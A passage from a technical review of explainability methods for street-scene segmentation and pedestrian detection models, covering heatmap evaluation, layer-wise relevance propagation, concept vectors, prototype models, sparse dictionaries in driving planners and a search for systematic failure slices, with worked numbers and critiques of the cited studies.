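Sakib and colleagues compared Seg-Grad-CAM, Seg-XRes-CAM, a form of occlusion on a fixed grid, and their own Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA), which combines a Seg-XRes-CAM map $A_g$ with an occlusion map $A_r$:

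$$A = \alpha A_g\odot(1+\beta A_r) + (1-\alpha)A_r, \qquad \alpha=0.65,\ \beta=0.35$$

The evaluation used three pretrained segmentation models and two general photo datasets, Pascal VOC and SBD. The appendix averages 11 runs on SBD and 6 on VOC. Occlusion had the largest target drop and the smallest off-target drop, while Seg-XRes-CAM was the most stable and the fastest.

| Measure | Seg-XRes-CAM, SBD | Seg-XRes-CAM, VOC | Occlusion, SBD | Occlusion, VOC |
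| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target deletion drop | 0.223 | 0.287 | at least 0.453 | at least 0.522 |
| Off-target drop, absolute | 0.268 | 0.982 | at most 0.177 | at most 0.249 |
| Stability | 0.978 | 0.978 | at most 0.827 | at most 0.821 |
| Insertion gain | 0.226 | 0.060 | 0.097 | 0.031 |

DEA had a larger target drop than Seg-XRes-CAM in all 17 runs, but it is much slower because it includes the occlusion runs. Sakib and colleagues present DEA as a compromise and don't claim it is best on every measure. They did no formal significance tests.

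For insertion gain, the order is almost reversed. Seg-Grad-CAM scored highest (0.281 on SBD and 0.123 on VOC) and occlusion scored lowest. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to insertion favouring broad maps. A developer could therefore choose the measure that suits the preferred heatmap, so an assessor should ask for the measure to be fixed in advance.

Occlusion's advantage on the deletion test is partly built in, because both measure the fall in $s(M)$ when part of the image is covered. Occlusion covers regions to make its heatmap, and the test then covers the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest. The result is fair if the question is which pixels lower $s(M)$ most when covered, but it is weaker evidence about what the model uses in an uncovered image.

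Sakib and colleagues trace the figure of 0.982 to one model, DeepLabV3, which averaged about 2.565, against 0.265 and 0.116 for the other two. Confidence can't fall by more than 100%, so a value above 1 is possible only if covering the background raised confidence in some images, by several times its starting level. This happens most easily where the model had barely detected the object to begin with. DeepLabV3's average therefore reflects a few such images more than the typical heatmap.

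Leakage has a further problem for road images because the target is usually small. If an adult occupies about 12,000 pixels of a Cityscapes image, 20% of the target is 2,400 pixels, while 20% of the rest of the image is about 417,000. Covering that much of the street could lower the model's confidence regardless of how the heatmap ranked the pixels.

The other problem is that the benchmark treats sensitivity outside the target as undesirable. If the model uses the bicycle to label the shins, a faithful heatmap has to mark the bicycle, and covering it should lower the rider score. The heatmap then gets a worse leakage score even though it is accurate. In the worked case, an off-target drop of 0.1 could come from a fault in the heatmap or from the model's use of context. Someone looking for context bias therefore has a reason to cover the bicycle by itself and run the model again.

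### Evaluations on street scenes

Pascal VOC and SBD consist of everyday photographs, often with one or a few large objects. Sakib and colleagues also reduced every image to 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, the adult 22 metres from a Cityscapes camera would shrink from 190 pixels tall to about 42, and one 70 metres away would shrink from 60 to about 13. The ranking of the methods might hold for street scenes, but nobody appears to have run the same tests on them.

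Existing street-scene evaluations are limited. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller (2024), in *Validation of ML Models from the Field of XAI for Computer Vision*, compared four methods, apparently on a single Cityscapes image reduced to 512 × 256 pixels. They recommend Grad-CAM, which took 4 seconds. The plain gradient took 18 seconds, and the two perturbation methods took 117 and 144 seconds.

The study's main measure was the share of highly ranked pixels that lie inside the ground truth mask. A copy of the mask would get a perfect score on this measure without using the model at all. The study included no faithfulness test. Its models were trained on general photographs and did poorly on the 122 Zurich images used to check them, with an IoU of about 0.23 for person. An assessor could make little use of the results other than the running times.

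*Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies methods of the Grad-CAM family to driving scenes. It also describes conservativeness, an easily checked property that requires the contributions in a heatmap to add up to the score they explain. Seg-Grad-CAM discards negative contributions, so it is not guaranteed to satisfy this property. According to *XAI Evaluation Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), there is still little research on evaluating explanations for segmentation.

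### Images that no camera would take

Occlusion, grid saliency and the deletion tests all run the model on altered images. A street with a grey rectangle in it is unlike anything in the training data. If confidence falls when the rectangle covers a wheel, the cause may be the missing wheel, the rectangle's sharp edges or its resemblance to a bollard. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which evaluates heatmaps for classifiers of extremely large images, warns that a deletion test can give a heatmap a good score because of the shape of the removed region rather than its content.

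Hoyer and colleagues searched over coarse maps, because fine ones can contain patterns that fool the network. For the digits, they tried five shades of grey and kept the one that harmed the label least. They also ignored the outermost pixels of each target region, where predictions are unsteady. These precautions reduce the problem, but the images still look artificial.

ROAR, a test for classifiers, goes further by also removing the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and retraining the model, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the heatmaps are then evaluated on a different model from the one in the car. A simpler option is to repeat the removal test without retraining, using a grey fill, a blurred fill and a realistic fill that continues the road behind the bicycle. If the rider label disappears with all three, the loss of the bicycle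 explains the change much better than the patch does.

The step size of a deletion curve also matters. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* deals with images where the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of the area. The first step of an ordinary deletion curve removes all of that evidence, so the curve can't show whether the heatmap ranked it first. The missed pedestrian 70 metres away covers about 0.06% of a Cityscapes image, so a curve with 1% steps would have the same problem.

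*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion only measure how the output responds along one sequence of damaged images. A high insertion score shows that the pixels kept in that sequence are enough to produce the label, but the network may compute the same label differently when it has the whole image.

### When explanations disagree

Two equally accurate models can have quite different explanations, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, measured it on real driving scenes, though not for segmentation. Their models predicted what the car would do from a graph of surrounding objects and their relative motion. They trained many models on the same data and kept those that performed within 5% of the best, leaving 100 tree-based models and 32 neural networks. For each scene, they used SHAP to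 rank more than 40 input features by importance.

Kendall's W measures how closely the models agree, from 0 if their rankings of the features have nothing in common to 1 if the rankings are identical. The tree-based models averaged 0.32, or 0.40 when they had identified the relevant object correctly. The neural networks averaged 0.07, or 0.14 when they had identified it correctly.

These numbers probably overstate the problem, because W covers the whole ranking, including the nearly arbitrary order of many features that hardly matter. Agreement on the few most important features was much better. But the low figures for neural networks are still concerning, because segmentation models are also neural networks and have far more parameters that can differ.

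Explanations that disagree in this way can all be correct, because one model may recognise cyclists by their wheels and another by their posture, with the same accuracy on the test set. This gives developers one more reason to make new heatmaps after retraining. The disagreement could also help them compare two candidates with equal scores. If only one relies on the wheel, tests with pushed bicycles should tell them apart.

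When two methods disagree about the same model and the same target region, either at least one heatmap is unfaithful or the methods measure different things. Seg-XRes-CAM reflects small changes to features, while occlusion reflects the loss of a whole patch, so they can both be right. Heatmap quality scores are not a dependable way to settle the disagreement, since Gipiškis and colleagues cite a study that found common measures unreliable, with high variance and sensitivity to implementation details. A more practical test is to make a change that should matter according to the heatmap, such as removing the bicycle, and see how the model's output responds.

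People can also manipulate heatmaps. In *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation*, Gipiškis (2025) demonstrated attacks that made explanation methods for segmentation produce arbitrary explanations. A supplier can also mislead an assessor without such an attack, by choosing the twenty most convincing heatmaps out of a thousand. Assessors should therefore select the images themselves, fix the method and its settings beforehand, and compute the heatmaps from the same version of the model that will run in the car.

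## Finding the concepts a model relies on

Suppose a heatmap for the walker's mislabelled shins highlights the front wheel of the bicycle. The model may have recognised a wheel, or it may have responded to a thin curved edge or to dark metal next to cloth. Each of these would cause errors on different streets. The heatmap shows only the location, so to find out what the model recognises there, researchers examine the units inside the network and try to link them to concepts such as a wheel or a leg.

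### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with an amount of relevance at the output and moves it back through the network one layer at a time. If unit $i$ in one layer contributed $z_{ij}$ to the value of unit $j$ in the next, then $i$ receives the matching share of $j$'s relevance:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad z_j=\sum_i z_{ij},\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

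Suppose a unit that supports the label "rider" has a relevance of 1 and a value of 4. Three units feed it. One responds to wheels and contributes 3, one responds to legs and contributes 2, and one responds to shoes on the ground and contributes −1. Dividing each contribution by 4 gives relevance shares of 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25, which add up to 1. Repeating this step down to the pixels produces a heatmap.

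The division causes trouble when large contributions cancel out. With contributions of 10 and −9.9, the total is 0.1 and the shares are 100 and −99, so the heatmap fills with noise. LRP-ε addresses this by adding a small constant to the denominator, LRP-γ by giving extra weight to positive contributions, and LRP-z⁺ by ignoring negative ones. In the rider example, LRP-z⁺ gives the wheels 0.6, the legs 0.4 and the shoes nothing, which hides the evidence against the label. An assessor comparing two explanations should check that both use the same variant of the rule.

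### One channel at a time

Each inner layer of a convolutional network consists of channels, which are grids showing where the image contains some pattern. L-CRP, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, uses LRP to explain a segmentation model one channel at a time. It starts by giving a relevance of 1 to every output pixel that the model assigned to a chosen class, and 0 to all others. The user can also limit the starting pixels to a smaller region, such as the shins. When the backward pass reaches a chosen layer, L-CRP keeps the relevance of one channel, sets that of the others to zero and continues to the image, producing a heatmap for that channel alone.

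To find out what a channel responds to, a person looks at the images in which it was most relevant, cropped to the relevant part. Dreyer and colleagues did this for a bus that DeepLabV3+ had segmented. The ordinary heatmap covered the whole bus. Of the two most relevant channels in one layer, one responded to bus wheels and the other to the yellow and black of a school bus. A developer could act on the second finding, because buses in most cities have other colours.

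Naming a channel takes human judgement, and one name may not describe all its uses. In the object detector YOLOv6, Dreyer and colleagues found a wavy-texture channel that helped the model recognise beds by their blankets, birds by their feathers and boats by the water around them. They therefore analyse each channel separately for each class.

L-CRP can also measure context bias. The context score of channel $i$ is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object, averaged over $n$ images:

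$$C_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{positive relevance of channel } i \text{ outside the object in image } k}{\text{all positive relevance of channel } i \text{ in image } k}$$

If a channel has 2 units of positive relevance on the walker's body and 6 on the bicycle, which lies outside the walker's ground truth mask, its context score in that image is 6/8, or 0.75. A developer can use a high score to decide which surroundings to remove in a test. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since the road under a car is reasonable evidence for a car.

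A score based on the channel's activation, meaning how strongly it responds at each position, would take less computation, but activation isn't specific to one object. A channel for giraffe skin responded to every giraffe in a picture, so the other giraffes counted as context for the one under study.

### Switching channels off

Dreyer and colleagues tested L-CRP on two segmentation models and two object detectors. They ranked a layer's channels by relevance, set them to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant, and measured how far the model's score for the object fell. They repeated this deletion test, which removes channels instead of pixels, across many layers with 100 random predictions. A larger result means the channels ranked as most relevant mattered more to the score. Results are comparable only within a row.

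| Model and data | Deletion, LRP-γ | Deletion, mean activation | Context correlation, L-CRP | Context correlation, activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNet, Cityscapes | 4.90 | 2.91 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| DeepLabV3+, Pascal VOC | 2.78 | 2.11 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 2.02 | 1.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv6, COCO | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Relevance clearly beat activation. However, the plain gradient did almost as well as LRP-γ on the UNet (4.81) and better on DeepLabV3+ (3.66). The test therefore supports ranking channels by their effect on the chosen class, but it doesn't show that LRP is the best way to measure that effect. LRP-γ gave more compact explanations. On DeepLabV3+, 34% of the channels accounted for 80% of the relevance, compared with 43% for the gradient. In a layer of 512 channels, that still leaves about 175 to inspect with LRP-γ.

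The last two columns concern the context scores. Dreyer and colleagues replaced the background with noise or plain colours, or blended these into it, and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. As expected, channels with high context scores tended to change most. L-CRP's scores were also closer in size to the measured changes, with a typical error of 0.17, compared with 0.40 for activation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the score and the change come from relevance, which can change a lot while the label stays the same.

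The result was weakest for the UNet, the only street-scene model. The UNet reached a mean IoU of just 35.1% on Cityscapes, with images reduced to 512 × 256 pixels, and may lack features that a competitive model relies on. The DeepLabV3+ tests used everyday photographs.

The most convincing evidence comes from changing the image. YOLOv6 seemed to use channels for dogs when it detected frisbees. Removing the dog from one photograph and filling in the gap made the model miss the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. The model therefore uses dogs as evidence for frisbees, although a 6% fall is usually far too small to cause a missed detection.

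Surfboards gave a similar result. In the training data, 97% of images with a surfboard also contained a person, but only 5% of images with a person contained a surfboard. Switching off person channels affected how well the model recognized surfboards more than switching off surfboard channels affected how well it recognized people. In some photographs, switching off 3 of 512 channels made the model miss the surfboard.

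All of these interventions used an object detector. The same test on a street-scene model would be to switch off the wheel channels and check whether the model's label for the shins changes from rider to person.

### Concept vectors fitted to labelled examples

L-CRP starts from the network's own channels, and perhaps none of them corresponds to a wheel. Concept vectors start from the concept. Someone marks the wheels in a set of images, runs the images through the trained network and records the activations of one layer. At each position $u$ of the layer's grid, these form a list of numbers $h_u$. Training then looks for one vector $v$ such that

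$$p_u=\sigma(v\cdot h_u)$$

is close to 1 on wheels and close to 0 elsewhere. Here $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network itself stays unchanged. The IoU between the predicted and the marked wheels, measured on new images, indicates how clearly the layer represents wheels.

The formula is deliberately simple. A photograph contains enough information to find the wheels, so a powerful enough classifier could find them in almost any layer, which would reveal little about the network. A weighted sum works only if the earlier layers have separated wheels from other things. Even then, a good wheel vector shows that the information is available at that layer, but not that the network uses it to label shins.

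Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, applied this technique to object detectors for driving. Many safety requirements come from everyday knowledge, such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". Detectors and segmentation models usually have no class for eyes, so their outputs alone are not enough to check such a rule. A concept vector for eyes adds the missing output. Schwalbe also used concept vectors to test whether a network represents related concepts in related ways, and to build simpler stand-in models whose logic a person can read.

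### Checking that arms belong to a person

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. At each pixel, let $a$ be the confidence that a body part is present, according to the concept vectors, and $b$ the detector's confidence that the pixel belongs to a person. In one version of the rule, the strength of the alarm is

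$$M=a\,(1-b)$$

If the vectors detect an arm with confidence 0.9 and the detector's confidence in a person, $b$, is 0.1, the alarm is 0.81. If $b$ is 0.95, the alarm drops to 0.045. In a street-scene model, $b$ would have to include the rider class, or every cyclist would set off the alarm.

The researchers tried this on two detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet, using everyday photographs and vectors for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. They counted an image as faulty if the detector missed a large enough patch of a person. For EfficientDet, one alarm setting caught at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct.

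The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many images were faulty. Schwalbe and colleagues give 27.7%, but judging by their recall-weighted scores, this seems to apply to Mask R-CNN, and the share for EfficientDet seems to be about 58%. If so, an alarm on every image would have caught all the faults and been correct about 58% of the time, so the rule added almost nothing at this setting. A stricter setting, at which at least 95% of alarms were correct, is more useful and could help a developer find failures to study. But it might catch only a tenth of the faulty images, which would be poor protection in a moving car.

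The concept vectors were not very accurate either. For Mask R-CNN, they reached an IoU of 0.44 for eyes, 0.33 for arms and legs, and about 0.2 for wrists and ankles. The scores for EfficientDet were lower. If the vectors miss the same limbs as the detector, the rule won't flag the error.

Inspecting the images that broke the rule most clearly still exposed specific errors. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around people whom an obstacle visually split into pieces, as a bicycle frame might. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest adding such cases to the training data. They also warn that anatomical assumptions in a rule could lead to unfair safety guarantees. For example, a rule based on detecting legs offers less protection to a wheelchair user with a blanket over their lap.

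### Concepts that include their background

A concept vector is learned from examples, so it can pick up the same shortcuts as the network it is supposed to explain. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto ten kinds of background and measured how well existing concept vectors found them. The study covered more than 50 concepts and seven networks, all classifiers or object detectors. The table gives the relative change in IoU compared with a mix of all backgrounds, averaged over the networks.

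| Concept | Road | Field | Indoors | Machinery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | −2.3% | +1.1% | −1.7% | −6.9% |
| Bicycle | +0.3% | +10.9% | −10.1% | −35.0% |
| Car | −6.8% | +10.9% | −17.8% | −27.5% |
| Dog | −1.1% | +3.5% | −7.6% | −13.2% |

The drops on roads, which the researchers find alarming, depend partly on how they fitted the vectors. When they fitted one vector to all the example images together, as in the table, 15 of 20 everyday concepts did worse on roads. When they fitted a separate vector to each image and averaged the results, only 11 did, and person and bicycle did slightly better on roads than elsewhere, by 1.9% and 4.3%. In a larger set of 50 concepts, most did worse on roads even with the averaged vectors, including red foxes (2.4%) and street signs (5.3%). The drop against machinery is larger and more consistent, possibly because machinery has a busy texture.

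The remedy is to paste the example objects onto random backgrounds before fitting the vector. One new background per image was enough, and accuracy on the original photographs barely fell. If a weakness disappears with the new backgrounds, it came from the example images; otherwise it may come from the network, which is what an assessor wants to know. A developer fitting a wheel vector to street photographs should replace the backgrounds in this way, because the wheels in them nearly always touch asphalt.

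Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether these biases predict actual failures. A fox vector that works badly on roads is a reason to test the network on images of foxes on roads, but it doesn't show that the network fails to detect them.

### Models that compare regions with prototypes

Developers can also build a network so that its labels depend on comparisons a person can inspect. A prototype model stores feature vectors that each represent a typical piece of an object, and labels a region by how closely the region's features match them. ProtoSeg, which Mikołaj Sacha and colleagues presented in 2023, applies this idea to semantic segmentation and was tested on datasets including Cityscapes. Each class has several prototypes, which the developers link to patches of training images, and a term in the training loss encourages prototypes of the same class to respond to different parts. If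 such a model mislabelled a shin, a developer could look up the closest match and might find a cyclist's leg in a training photograph. ProtoSeg's mean IoU was a few points lower than that of the conventional model it was built on.

Feature vectors can match even when a person would see no match. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that JPEG compression, which hardly changes how images look, could change which prototypes the images matched in a prototype classifier.

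Feifel's dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (defended December 2025), tested a prototype design on Cityscapes. The model draws boxes around pedestrians and uses four prototypes. The table below gives its miss rate, averaged over several permitted rates of "ghost" detections, and that of a later model organised by body parts. In the table, near and far pedestrians are clearly visible people in the foreground and background, respectively.

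| Detector | Test images | Near pedestrians missed | Far pedestrians missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | Cityscapes | 1.16% | 3.07% |
| With prototypes | Cityscapes | 0.16% | 3.66% |
| Conventional, also segments body parts | Synthetic | 2.71% | 1.95% |
| With body-part vectors | Synthetic | 2.44% | 1.69% |

The detector with prototypes seems to do better on near pedestrians and slightly worse further away, but the prototypes may not be the reason for the improvement. When Feifel retrained the conventional detector and used this measure to monitor training, its score for near pedestrians improved from 2.61% to 1.16%, a bigger gain than the one seen with the prototypes.

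The explanations are less convincing than the accuracy. Feifel collected the five pedestrians that best matched each of the four prototypes and found it hard to tell what set the four groups apart. Pedestrians and background are separable, but the plotted distances to all four prototypes lie between roughly 2.42 and 2.44 for both. A pedestrian and a piece of background therefore differ by less than about 1% in their distance to a prototype, which is weak support for explaining a detection as "this looks like that".

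### Body parts and semantic bottlenecks

Feifel's later design replaces the prototypes with one vector each for head, torso, arm and leg. During training, the loss pulls the features of arm pixels towards the arm vector and pushes background features away from it. The model then labels a pixel as arm when its features are close enough to that vector. Unlike the prototypes, each vector has a known meaning from the start, because the training labels mark the body parts.

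This did not clearly reduce accuracy. With the image encoder in the table, the body-part model did slightly better than its conventional counterpart. With another encoder it did slightly worse, missing 3.38% of near pedestrians compared with 3.24% for the conventional model. These results are for synthetic images. When Feifel tested the model on Cityscapes without training it on real images, it missed about 10% of near pedestrians.

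The features form the intended groups. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the body-part model scored 0.85 and the conventional one 0.52. Since training rewards this separation, the score mostly confirms that training worked.

The body-part explanation is a good account of why the model labelled a pixel "leg", but a poor account of why the car would brake. The model outputs pedestrian boxes as well as body parts, but no component assembles a pedestrian from the parts. Simple rules only compare the two outputs afterwards, for instance by checking that a box contains at least one body part. A leg inside a box makes the detection more plausible, but it doesn't show that the model drew the box because of the leg.

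A semantic bottleneck is more likely to explain the final output, because all information has to pass through its named concepts. Max Losch and colleagues built one into a street-scene segmentation network in 2019. They replaced a layer of thousands of unnamed channels with a few dozen trained to represent materials and object parts, such as wheels. The modified network was about as accurate as the original.

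That good result could be partly due to leakage. A wheel channel contains a number at every position, and small variations in these numbers can give later layers information unrelated to wheels. An assessor could test for this by rounding each concept to a plain yes or no and measuring the accuracy again. Dreyer and colleagues also object that a map of active wheel channels doesn't show which of them contributed to a particular label. Running a relevance method from the output back to the bottleneck would address this.

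### Sparse dictionaries in driving models

Concept vectors and bottlenecks find only the concepts that someone thought to label. Sparse dictionaries need no labels at first. They address the problem that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the most common kind, rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at once:

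$$z=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices so that $\hat{x}$ is as close to $x$ as possible. Because each input can use only a few features, each feature tends to specialise. People can then look at the images that activate a feature and try to name it.

Two studies from 2026 apply sparse dictionaries to networks that plan a car's path, rather than to segmentation models. The studies are relevant here because the same technique would work on a segmentation encoder.

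Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained a planner that uses one front camera. The planner combines the image with the car's past motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on) in a list of 384 numbers, which they decomposed into features. They then grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes. The four resulting groups corresponded to left turns, right turns, slow or stopped driving, and fast straight driving. They recovered the route instruction from the most active group in 98.3% of scenes.

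This is less impressive than it sounds because the instruction is one of the planner's inputs, and at least three quarters of the scenes must have been straight driving. The method was right 99.8% of the time for straight driving and 86.4% of the time for right turns.

Gagvani and colleagues therefore also measured how much the features depend on the camera image. They ran 9,000 images through the model with different combinations of instruction and past motion. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds or so did not depend on the image, so a feature that seems to represent "red light" could easily represent "the car is already stopped" instead. The exact shares depend on which instructions and motions the researchers combined.

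Editing the image separates these possibilities. When the researchers changed traffic lights or added stop signs while keeping the other inputs fixed, some features responded consistently, so those features depend on visible objects. Turning some individual features up or down steadily changed the planned path's sideways position, curvature or braking.

### Matching features to the scene

In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three driving world models, which both predict the scene and plan the car's actions. They decomposed the visual activations at three layers of each model. Their dictionary has 1,024 blocks, each covering up to four directions instead of one, so a single block can represent a car in several variations. At each image position, 64 blocks are active. A block can also contribute to neighbouring positions,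 which helps represent large surfaces such as roads.

On average, the dictionary reproduced 75% of the variation in the activations, compared with 68% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The comparison favours the dictionary because its 64 blocks of four directions can use 256 numbers per position, while the autoencoder had 64. Both methods failed to reproduce at least a quarter of the variation, and nobody knows whether the missing part matters for safety.

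Tao and colleagues named the blocks by comparing their responses with labelled regions of the scene. The labels for cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights came from map data and other perception models, and covered 300 images from 50 drives. For each element, they used 232 images to choose the block whose response best matched the labelled regions, then tested that block on 66 others. This method is similar to using a label map to explain a different driving model.

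They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that a block covers with the share of its response that falls on marked pixels. A perfect match scores 1. Roads reached 0.67, but the average over the four elements was only about 0.35, so calling one of these the "car block" is a rough description. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the marked regions, which other models produced automatically.

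### Editing features to prevent a collision

In one scene, SimWAM, one of the three world models in the study, planned a path that hit a box truck in simulation. When Tao and colleagues added a direction within a block that responds to the rears of cars, the car approached more slowly and avoided the truck. In another scene, they removed a block that responds to roads, and the car slowed down, took a different path and avoided a delivery truck. Both edits worked in three runs with different random noise.

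These edits were very large. The first changed the activations by 10.3 times their original size and the second by 2.5 times. The researchers had also fitted the first direction on another scene to make the car slow down, so its effect here isn't surprising. The car slowed even when they applied the direction only outside the truck's region, so the edit may have slowed the car in general without correcting how the model represented the truck.

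The control tests partly support the choice of edits. None of three random directions in the car block prevented the first collision, so the chosen direction mattered. The evidence for the road block is weaker, because the vehicle also avoided the truck under one of three random changes to that block.

The two scenes come from a set of 16 selected crash cases, eight from SimWAM and eight from a second world model, DriveLaW. In 11 of the 16, the chosen edit prevented the collision in all three runs. The car also passed every other driving check in all three runs, such as staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, in only six of those cases. Tao and colleagues searched for the edits on these same scenes, so 11 out of 16 doesn't estimate how often an edit would work in a new scene. Each test lasted just four seconds, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting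 to the car.

The same kind of experiment on a segmentation model would be easier to interpret because the output is a label instead of a manoeuvre. A developer could find a wheel feature using one set of images, then remove that feature while the model processes new images of people pushing bicycles, and count how many shins have their label change from rider to person. Repeating this with images of cyclists would show how many correct labels depend on the feature.

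## Searching real and simulated images for systematic failures

Removing a wheel feature is a useful test only if somebody already suspects that the model relies on wheels. An auditor usually starts with only a few thousand labelled images and a list of the pedestrians the model missed, without knowing what those pedestrians have in common. The task is to find slices (subsets of the test data that share a property, such as dark clothing) where the error rate is clearly above average. Such a slice is a systematic weakness and, under ISO 21448, a candidate triggering condition.

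A slice must be defined by some property other than the errors themselves, because a slice containing every missed pedestrian would have an error rate of 100% but would not explain the failures. Street photographs rarely come with labels for such properties. The Cityscapes labels mark which pixels belong to a person, but not whether the person is a child or is pushing a bicycle.

### Tagging pedestrians and searching combinations

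Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, generate the missing information automatically. Their method has five steps:

1. List the dimensions of the ODD that matter. For pedestrians, they chose gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour and blur, each with two values, plus size. They added occlusion or "construction worker" for some datasets.
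2. Cut each pedestrian out of the image and tag the crop with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. For age, CLIP picks whichever of "young" and "adult" fits better.
3. Record whether the model under test found each pedestrian, based on IoU.
4. Run SliceLine, a search algorithm for tables, on every single attribute and every pair of attributes.
5. Check 60 crops per attribute by hand to estimate how often the tags are right, and correct the error rates accordingly.

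Nine two-valued dimensions give 18 single attributes and 36 × 4 = 144 pairs, or 162 possible slices. SliceLine ranks them by a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises a small slice:

$$\text{score}=0.95\,(R-1)-0.05\left(\frac{1}{f}-1\right)$$

Here $R$ is the slice's error rate divided by that of the whole dataset, and $f$ is the slice's share of the data. A slice containing 1% of the data loses 4.95 points, so its error rate has to be more than six times the average for the score to be positive.

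Before the search, Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians who cover few pixels. CLIP can't tag them reliably, and size would otherwise dominate the results. An assessor should compare this cutoff with the required detection distance, because a child 45 metres from a Cityscapes camera is only about 55 pixels tall.

The search can find only weaknesses that its list of dimensions covers. This list has no entry for pushing a bicycle, so people doing that would be scattered across the other slices. Someone has to think of a new entry, but adding it then takes only one more pair of descriptions.

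### Correcting for wrong tags

Wrong tags usually make a weakness look milder than it is, because they mix easy cases into the slice. Let $e_C$ be the error rate among tagged objects and $e_{\neg C}$ the rate among untagged ones. Let $p_C$ be the share of tagged objects that really have the property, and $p_{\neg C}$ the share of untagged objects that really lack it. If the model's error rate is $e_S$ for objects with the property and $e_{\neg S}$ for objects without it, whether or not the tag was right, then

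$$e_C=p_C\,e_S+(1-p_C)\,e_{\neg S},\qquad e_{\neg C}=(1-p_{\neg C})\,e_S+p_{\neg C}\,e_{\neg S}$$

and solving for the true error rate of the slice gives

$$e_S=\frac{e_C\,p_{\neg C}-e_{\neg C}\,(1-p_C)}{p_C+p_{\neg C}-1}$$

Suppose the tag is right for 80% of tagged objects and 95% of untagged ones, and the observed error rates are 30% and 10% respectively. The true error rate is then (0.30 × 0.95 − 0.10 × 0.20)/0.75 = 0.265/0.75, or about 35%, for objects in the slice and about 9% for all others.

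The correction widens the gap between the two groups from 20 points to almost 27 (20 divided by 0.75). If the two tag accuracies add up to little more than one, the divisor is close to zero and the correction mostly magnifies noise. Gannamaneni and colleagues discard slices where this happens.

They tried the correction on a classifier of celebrity portraits whose true attributes people had already recorded. Among women wearing hats, the classifier's true error rate was 69%. The estimate from the tags alone was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The correction can also overestimate the error rate. For people with a hat and no beard, the corrected rate was 69% and the true rate was 51%.

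### When the tagger and the model fail on the same people

The formula assumes that tagging errors and model errors are independent, which is doubtful for street scenes because a dim, half-hidden figure is hard both for CLIP to tag and for the model to segment. The three made-up cases in the table below all have the observed error rates from the worked example (300 misses among 1,000 tagged people and 400 among 4,000 untagged people).

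| Group | People | Misses, independent errors | Misses, model fails where the tag is missing | Misses, model fails where the tag is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the property, tagged | 800 | 283 | 280 | 140 |
| Lacks it, tagged anyway | 200 | 17 | 20 | 160 |
| Has it, not tagged | 200 | 71 | 180 | 35 |
| Lacks it, not tagged | 3,800 | 329 | 220 | 365 |
| True slice error | | 35% | 46% | 17.5% |

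The correction gives 35% in every case. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive the additional terms that would fix this, and their experiments suggest that the errors are not always independent. They leave the terms out because estimating them takes too much human labelling. The 60 crops per attribute are not enough either, because at a 5% error rate they contain about three misses.

### Weaknesses in three perception models

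The researchers applied the method to two public models, the detector Faster R-CNN and the semantic segmentation model SETR. They also applied it to an industrial partner's Panoptic-FCN, a segmentation model that labels pixels and separates individuals. Only Panoptic-FCN was tested on railway scenes.

| Model | Output | Test images | Average error | Slice with the highest corrected error | Corrected error |
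| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | Boxes | BDD100K | 5.7% | Sharp image, occluded (319 people) | 22.1% |
| SETR | Class per pixel | Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin (690 people) | 10.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN | Class per pixel, plus individuals | RailSem19 | 64% | Young, dark skin (173 people) | 100% |

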